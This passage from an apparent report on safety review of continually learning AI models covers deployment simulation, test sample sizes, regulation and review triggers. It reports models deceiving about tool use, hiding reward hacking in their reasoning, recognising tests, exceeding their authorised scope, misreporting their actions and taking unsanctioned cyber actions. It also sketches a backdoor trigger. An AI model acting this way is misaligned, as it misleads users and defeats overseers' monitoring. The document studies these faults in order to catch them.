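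The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it reviews releases. It had used tests for faults such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and they hadn't directly blocked releases. Now these faults, along with poor reliability and personality problems, can block a release even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The company also added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

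### Replaying real conversations

Tests for sycophancy came too late for GPT-4o because a fixed set of tests covers only the faults that somebody has thought of. OpenAI has since developed a broader method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with the new model's answers in place of the old ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

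1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Count the known kinds with an AI grader, and use each rate as a forecast for the release.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

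The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the behaviour of the last three models in 20 categories, ranging from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

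The forecasts usually predicted correctly whether a problem would get better or worse. For disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

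Williams and colleagues found that assuming every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's predicted GPT-5.4's rates almost as well as the simulation did. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. The method therefore seems most useful when behaviour has changed a lot, and large changes are what a developer most needs to detect after months of learning.

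The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because a developer can fix software but can't control what users ask.

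Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it answered yes for 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test suite. If CodeBot has learned to be careful whenever a request looks like a test, replayed conversations give it far fewer clues that it is being tested.

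The method can't cover requests unlike any in the stored conversations, such as those that a new tool, a new group of customers or a world event might prompt. The simulation also replaces only one answer at a time, so it can't show how a user and a new model might lead each other astray over a long conversation, although simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts in early experiments. The graders for deception rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reflect its actual reasoning.

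If a live system has already trained on some of the stored conversations, its snapshot may answer them unusually well, so the developer should replay only conversations that the system never trained on. A company releasing its first snapshot has no outsiders' conversations to replay, and its staff's conversations are a poor substitute because outsiders will ask about other things.

Public conversations are a workable alternative to private data. The researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to justify approving a release.

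### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a snapshot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So if n trials produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A clean result on 100 questions still allows a failure rate of 3%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials, and a product with 10 million conversations a day could then still fail up to 100 times a day.

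The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Asking 300 questions a thousand times each gives 300,000 trials but reveals little about any other question. It also assumes that testers notice every failure, which is optimistic when they have never seen that kind of failure before. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could exclude only new kinds with a rate above about 0.003%, whereas the 3/n rule would have given a limit of 0.0004%. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

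Comparing two snapshots takes large samples as well. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it is about 2,300. These numbers are manageable for short answers that software can grade, but not for agent tasks that take hours each.

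A developer who compares 20 categories at the 5% level should expect about one to appear to have changed even if none has. That category is worth retesting on new prompts before the developer delays the release or announces an improvement.

### Behaviour as an agent

An agent acts through tools, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its answer. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Testers therefore need to cut off the snapshot's access to real systems, not just tell it to avoid them.

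Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because the candidate may try to run a command that the original model never ran. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 employee sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the simulating model had only the original session, the figure was 11.6%.

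OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with an in-house live system could run a similar simulation using its staff's sessions, as long as it gives the snapshot the narrower tools that outsiders will have.

Many checks on agents depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, which can mislead testers, as a training mistake at Google showed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During this small run, which wasn't part of any production model, words related to reward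 hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

Anyone judging that model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The same could happen gradually in a live system if its reward depends, even indirectly, on what it writes while thinking. Before trusting a snapshot's reasoning, the developer should check what the reward was based on during training and compare the reasoning with what the snapshot did. These checks are becoming more important. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating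 information in it.

### Signs of poisoned learning data

Poisoning means adding material to a system's training data to change its behaviour. A common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a certain trigger. For example, an attacker might get CodeBot to write insecure code only for programmers whose files mention a particular bank. A live system is an attractive target because anyone who uses it can contribute to its learning stream.

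Random tests are almost useless against a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one request in a billion, 300,000 random trials have a 0.03% chance of including it. The search has to start with the data record instead. Suspicious signs include:

- a rare phrase that keeps appearing with the same unusual answer
- many near-identical interactions from new accounts
- a few users who supply most of the feedback on one subject

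Testers can then insert the suspicious phrases into ordinary requests and compare the snapshot's answers with the previous snapshot's. If an answer is worse, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the material arrived and retrain without it. The developer needs to search the older data again only after learning what a new kind of attack looks like.

A small amount of data may be enough to do harm. Bakman and colleagues cite research in which overtraining a model on ten harmless examples broke its refusals. A live system mixes each user's contribution with many others, which should dilute the effect. Bakman and colleagues' own one-step failure would also be hard for a user to cause, because the researchers controlled the whole training process. They leave attacks through data alone to future work. For now, the more likely source of such a flaw is an employee with access to the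 trainer, or a base model from somebody else.

### Outside testers

Outside testers don't depend on the release going ahead, and they bring their own tests, which are less likely to have appeared in the live system's learning stream. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes independent outside testing in each of its three areas of misuse. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor, but recognised in its reasoning much more often that it was being tested. The second finding makes the first less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

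The testers need the exact snapshot and configuration that customers will get, the snapshot's cut-off, and the earlier findings. Seeing the model's reasoning also helps, though perhaps only a little. Williams and colleagues' WildChat forecasts for deception and similar faults were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, and this difference may be due to chance.

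### Release, repair or refusal

The developer should write down the limits for each test before seeing the results. OpenAI had no agreed limit for sycophancy in April 2025, so when it was ready to launch an update, it had to weigh the update's popularity against a few testers' unease. With limits in place, the developer can release the snapshot, repair it and test it again, or refuse to release it.

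Repair is appropriate when the fault is well understood and the developer has a way to contain it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In September it released Astra as its first model at the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had left the ability in place and strengthened the protections around it, including training against jailbreaks and monitoring of the model's actions. If a repair changes the weights, as training against jailbreaks does, the developer has to start the tests again. If it changes only a filter, the ability tests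 are still valid, and the developer can repeat just the tests of refusals and of the complete product.

It is right to refuse to release a snapshot if the fault is broad, its cause is unclear or repairing it would take longer than training a successor. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both counts. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it also went beyond what users had asked for without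 checking with them.

These are faults in honesty and behaviour as an agent. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, so the decision is good evidence that such faults can now stop a flagship release.

Refusing to release a snapshot doesn't fix the live system it came from. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. If a company with a live system set a lower bar for staff, they would keep working with a fault that was too serious for outsiders. The next snapshot will have the same fault unless the developer finds out what in the learning stream or the reward caused it.

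## When a newer snapshot needs a fresh review

A live system can produce a new snapshot every day, but a full review takes weeks. A developer who wants to release snapshots more often than it can fully review them needs a rule for which ones can go out after a quick check. Companies and regulators already face a milder version of this problem, because ordinary models also get updates between major releases.

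### What triggers a review under company policies

Early company policies scheduled new tests according to computing power and time. In its May 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to retest a model every time its effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

A trigger based on computing power suits new models, which usually take far more compute to train than their predecessors, but it would almost never go off for a live system. If CodeBot's learning uses 1% of its original training compute each week, its total compute will take 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, to reach six times the original.

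A time limit triggers a review regardless of how fast the system is changing, and a short one can rush the testers. Anthropic (2026) describes finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because rushed testers may miss some of what a model can do.

Current policies depend more on judgements about ability. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before first releasing it. A later version needs another full assessment if Google believes that the version's meaningful new abilities or material increase in performance could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To decide whether one is needed, staff run lighter checks on checkpoints at the end of a post-training run, the stage that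 turns a text predictor into an assistant. They look at the model's size, origin and benchmark scores, and may add automated tests for dangerous abilities.

Google's practice of comparing each version with the last fully assessed checkpoint is the closest existing one to a rule for snapshots, but it would need two changes to work for a live system. First, the developer would have to schedule the lighter checks, because Google does them after a training run ends and a live system's training has no end. Second, the developer should make a loss of caution a trigger for a new assessment. Google tests for other faults separately, but only gains in ability trigger a new assessment, so a CodeBot that had learned nothing new but had stopped refusing to write malware wouldn't trigger one.

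OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or download the weights. Every covered model goes through automated tests with limits set in advance. If the results are unclear, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or biology lab studies.

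Only testing can show whether an update brought an unexpected gain, so this policy implies at least a quick check of every snapshot. OpenAI also presumes that a model fine-tuned from one below its High danger level needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. That is sensible for a single fine-tuned model, but a developer who applied it from each snapshot to the next could go through hundreds of updates without a full review. The triggers may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

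Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new one. It also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together, which would suit a series of snapshots. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and these rules cover when to publish an analysis, so they don't by themselves determine which tests a particular snapshot gets.

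Some companies have no rule on when to run evaluations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies and lists nine that address how often to run them. The other three are Cohere's, xAI's and NVIDIA's.

### Whether the policies cover the live system

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cover some internal deployment, though less fully than public release. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for internal uses it considers high-risk.

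OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A model at the Critical level, such as GPT-6 Astra, needs safeguards even during development. The framework also calls for halting development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For a live system, that would mean switching off the learning, though staff could perhaps keep using the frozen weights.

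OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and adds protection against large-scale misuse for outside customers. A live system is in the first two stages at once because staff use it while it trains, so it would need both containment and close monitoring.

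If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed before, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. Its regular reports also cover internal models that do large-scale research without human direction. None of the three policies specifies how much an internal system may change before it must be tested again.

### The European Union

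The EU's AI Act has specific rules for systems that keep learning, but only if they are high-risk, like software that screens job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

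Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on the market don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires providers to prevent or reduce feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. A hiring system that learns from managers' decisions could create such a loop if the managers follow its recommendations.

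The exception in Article 43(4) doesn't quite fit a snapshot, because a snapshot doesn't learn after release. The definition in Article 3(23) has much the same effect, since replacing one snapshot with another isn't a substantial modification if the first assessment planned for it. The plan would have to be fairly specific, because an assessor can't tell whether the later version will comply if the provider plans only to release whatever the live system has learned by June.

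The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats the main pretraining run and all later development by the same provider as part of one model's life. A live system and all its snapshots would therefore probably count as one model, and the provider would have to keep updating one assessment.

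The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, covers these updates in Measure 7.6. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published by OpenAI in May 2026, describes how the company applies the measure. OpenAI reassesses a model's risks and updates its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further training, riskier uses or a serious incident. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. Under the Code, if the company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new assessment, it has to finish the assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

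OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It makes exceptions if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The second exception makes sense for companies that release a few models a year. But a company that releases a more capable snapshot every three weeks could in theory rely on it indefinitely, unless each snapshot gets its own assessment.

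### California, New York and the US government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Google's two-part test is one way to decide. A developer of snapshots could satisfy this requirement by publishing its limits on drift.

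SB 53's method of counting computing power is better suited to continual learning. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A live system that starts just below the threshold can therefore cross it by learning. The law also covers systems that never leave the company, since large developers must manage the risk of catastrophe from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk.

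New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after the governor agreed on amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. A company with a sound method for identifying substantial modifications in California should be able to use much the same method in New York. Both states built on what companies were already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. As a result, companies are largely left to decide how much change is too much, which is the hardest question.

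Pre-release review by the US government grew out of voluntary agreements that the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements give it access to "major new models" before and after their release. That wording suits a flagship model released once a year, but it is hard to apply to the twentieth snapshot of a system that keeps learning, which may be almost the same as the nineteenth yet very different from the first. A company could resolve this by offering the government's testers every snapshot that gets a full internal review.

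### What medical devices can teach

A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get a different result after an update. A snapshot is close to a locked algorithm, except that randomness and any memory feature can change its answer to the same input.

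Normally a manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with data, this could mean a new application for every round of retraining. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI software, from December 2024, asks for three parts:

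- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, covering the data, the retraining, the standards the new version must meet and the way users will get it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another

Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of the nodules in a separate set of scans, raise no more false alarms than the authorised version, and do no worse on images from the old scanners. The company can release the new version to hospitals without a new application as long as it meets all three requirements. If the company wants the software to detect heart disease as well, it has to apply again, because that would change what the device is for.

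The procedure carries over to snapshots quite well. The developer describes the expected changes before they happen, sets the tests and limits, and obtains one approval for a series of versions. Setting the limits in advance also makes it harder to relax one when a popular new version narrowly misses it.

The content of the plan is much harder to carry over. The nodule software has one purpose and a right answer for each scan, so a few measurements are enough to judge whether a new version is acceptable. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, many without a right answer. The FDA also authorises specific changes, whereas what a live system learns depends on the work it happens to do. CodeBot's developer could write a good plan for learning new software libraries, with tests for correct and secure code. But CodeBot might also learn to exploit security holes from the same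 sessions, which a plan limited to libraries wouldn't cover. A plan for a general-purpose system would have to specify what must *not* change, such as its refusals and its level of dangerous ability, and require a full review of any other unexpected change.

### Whether rules for fixed models can work at all

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that much current regulation treats a model as a finished product and will fit learning systems badly. He acknowledges that his predictions are speculative because no general-purpose model that keeps learning was on the market when he wrote.

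He first considers which models the law covers. The EU and California use the computing power spent on training as a rough guide to a model's ability, which becomes less reliable if the model keeps gaining abilities while people use it. If each user's copy learns separately, there will eventually be at least as many models as users. Audits lose value for a similar reason. A test before release can show that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but the model might then spend a year learning in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

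Liability also becomes less clear. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent probably couldn't have foreseen or tested for this change, and the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. Rules that apply to companies rather than models don't fully solve this problem, because they mostly govern what a developer does before release, and the harmful change came afterward.

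The best reply is that the law can regulate how a system changes. The FDA's change plans and Article 43(4) already do this by approving a range of changes in advance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests further tools, including detailed logs of what a system has learned, an expiry date for each evaluation, and ongoing certification based on live monitoring, though it recognises that none of them is fully developed. There is also no natural point at which a learning system becomes a new version, but a regulator could choose an arbitrary one, as it does with speed limits.

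Releasing fixed snapshots is a simpler answer to part of Wilf-Townsend's argument. Outsiders get a model whose weights don't change, so an audit of those weights remains valid, and the insurance agent can't retrain the model by using it. The live system keeps changing, but if it stays in-house, the company that controls it also has the expertise, so rules for companies suit that case well. His objections still mostly apply when customers fine-tune a snapshot or pay for a custom checkpoint that keeps learning from their data. The continuous monitoring he expects regulators to want would then involve watching how particular customers use their systems, which he warns could raise serious privacy concerns.

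### How small steps add up

Daily comparisons can miss a slow drift. Suppose CodeBot refused 95% of a set of dangerous requests at its last full review, and its refusal rate has since fallen by 0.2 percentage points a day. The developer requires a new review after a fall of more than 3 points.

| Days since the full review | Refusal rate | Fall since the day before | Fall since the full review |
|---|---|---|---|
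| 1 | 94.8% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 93.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 91.8% | 0.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 75 | 80.0% | 0.2 points | 15.0 points |

If the developer compares each snapshot with the one before, the rule never requires a review, even though CodeBot complies with four times as many dangerous requests by day 75. Comparing each snapshot with the last fully reviewed one triggers a review on day 16.

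A stricter daily limit wouldn't be practical. By the previous section's formula for comparing two snapshots, the developer would need to send each version about 190,000 requests to reliably detect a fall of 0.2 points, but only about 1,050 to detect a fall of 3 points.

Adding up the daily differences can also mislead, depending on the measure. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the values for many small steps add up to much less than the value for one large step covering the same distance. For these requests, the 75 daily values add up to about 0.0016. Comparing day 75 directly with the full review gives 0.094, about 60 times as much.

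### A two-level rule

The rule proposed below combines Google's choice of reference with limits set in advance, as in an FDA change plan. Its numbers are only illustrations.

**Every snapshot intended for release gets a quick check.** Software sends it 2,000 dangerous requests and a set of harmless ones, and runs a short set of tests for dangerous abilities, honesty and behaviour as an agent. The software compares the results with those of the last fully reviewed snapshot. The developer also repeats the checks for secrets, because even one day's learning can include a password.

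**Full review, if any of these happens:**

1. The measured refusal rate is more than 2 points below that of the last fully reviewed snapshot.
2. A score for dangerous ability, dishonesty or unauthorised action passes its own limit.
3. The developer changes the training method, the kind of data the system learns from, the tools or the group of people with access.
4. Six months have passed since the last full review.

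The developer in the example can tolerate a fall of 3 points, but the first limit is set at 2 because the measurement is noisy. If the full review established the original rate of 95% precisely, a check with 2,000 independent requests has a standard error of about half a point. With a limit of 3 points, the check would miss a true fall of 3 points about half the time. A limit of 2 points reduces that to about 5%, and an unchanged system would almost never show a fall that large.

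The third and fourth conditions cover changes that the quick check can't measure. A new tool can make an unchanged model more dangerous, and a fixed set of questions may miss a new fault, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. The time limit ensures that people eventually look for faults nobody had thought to test for. The developer should regularly replace some of the questions and run the new ones on the old reviewed snapshot too, so that the comparison stays fair.

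Each full review creates a new reference, so small declines can still add up from one review to the next. If each review accepts a refusal rate 3 points below the previous one, five reviews bring CodeBot from 95% to 80%, even though each drop was approved. The developer therefore also needs an absolute minimum, for example 92%, which no review can lower just because the latest snapshot falls short of it.

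American law guards against something similar in medical devices. Manufacturers can often get a new device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. When Congress created change control plans, it required manufacturers to compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA cleared or approved before any updates under a plan.

The two-level rule allows frequent releases only if the live system drifts little during a full review. Let v be the rate of drift, T the length of the review and L the largest drift the developer will tolerate. By the time the review ends, the newest snapshot has drifted by about vT from the one under review. If vT is greater than L, the newest snapshot already needs its own full review.

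If the system drifts 0.2 points a day and the limit is 3 points, the review has to take less than 15 days. If it takes three weeks, the newest snapshot will be 4.2 points away from the reviewed one, and the developer can release only the snapshot it has just reviewed. To release newer ones after a quick check, the developer would have to shorten the review or slow the drift, for example by replaying safety examples while the live system learns. Raising the limit would also satisfy the formula, but it would let outsiders use a snapshot that differs more from anything the reviewers have examined.

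## How long to wait before release

There is no standard delay before release. Cursor ships a new version of Composer about five hours after it starts collecting the data used to train that version. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in-house for six weeks before announcing it, and then gave it only to selected partners.

A developer may wait for secrets to lose their value, testers to finish, defenders to prepare, or faults to show up in everyday use. It makes sense to estimate these waits separately, because each depends on different evidence and some can overlap.

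### Waiting for secrets to age

The length of this wait depends on how long a company takes to change every password and key in the learning stream, which it can measure, and on when it will announce a product, which it usually knows roughly.

Waiting is a poor way to protect product plans if the developer releases snapshots regularly, because new plans keep arriving. Suppose staff start discussing each product with CodeBot about six months before its launch. Any snapshot may then contain plans for a product that is still nearly six months from launch, so the developer would have to hold every snapshot for that long. A developer who wants to release sooner has to keep the plans out of the learning stream. A wait of a few days is enough only for secrets that the company can cancel, such as access keys.

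### Waiting for testers

The developer's own tests take as long as the slowest test that can't be sped up with more computers. Software can run thousands of short questions in parallel, but an expert trying to misuse the model needs days, and an agent task can last a week.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times for outside testers that companies and testers had disclosed by spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked and corrected only part of it. Reports by the evaluation organisation METR confirm two of the entries. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before that model's release. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

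| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
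| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 began that early, and its active testing took three weeks. Many companies don't publish these times, so the cases in the table may not be typical. Outsiders tested some older models for much longer. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and people tested successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch. But those models were still changing during testing, so the work was different from evaluating a finished model.

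The wait before release can be too short for testers to produce any result. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

Usage limits can also keep testers from making full use of the waiting period. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Detecting a rise in some failure from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 trials per version. Testing the new snapshot would therefore take 23 days at 100 trials a day, but less than five at 500. A developer in a hurry can save more time by raising the limit than by cutting the tests.

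The testers' time should start when they receive the finished snapshot with its final filters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked. Sometimes a tester gets no time at all, as when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, although the institute had tested Mythos 5 (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

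More testing time doesn't remove all uncertainty. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Three more weeks of the same tests wouldn't have settled which figure was better. METR also concluded that a normal pre-release evaluation can't show whether future models might merely learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

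### Waiting for defenders

If a snapshot is much better than earlier models at finding security holes, the people who maintain important software may need to use it before attackers can. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of the model's large gain in ability, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar plan to give GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, then to a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

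This kind of delay helps only if defenders have the snapshot in the meantime. The length of the delay should depend on how quickly they can use the snapshot to find serious security holes, repair them and get the repairs installed. A developer could ask these defenders for a weekly count of serious holes they have found but not yet fixed everywhere, and widen access once the count has fallen well below its peak.

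Some evidence suggests that a head start for defenders is worth having. thezvi's *GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI added that this opportunity for defenders may narrow as attacking skills improve.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen, and a few more weeks would do little to help hospitals. A developer whose snapshot could help somebody make a pathogen should rely on refusals and filters, and hold back the snapshot until they work.

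Most monthly snapshots won't be much more dangerous than the last, and those need no head start for defenders at all.

### Waiting for faults to appear in use

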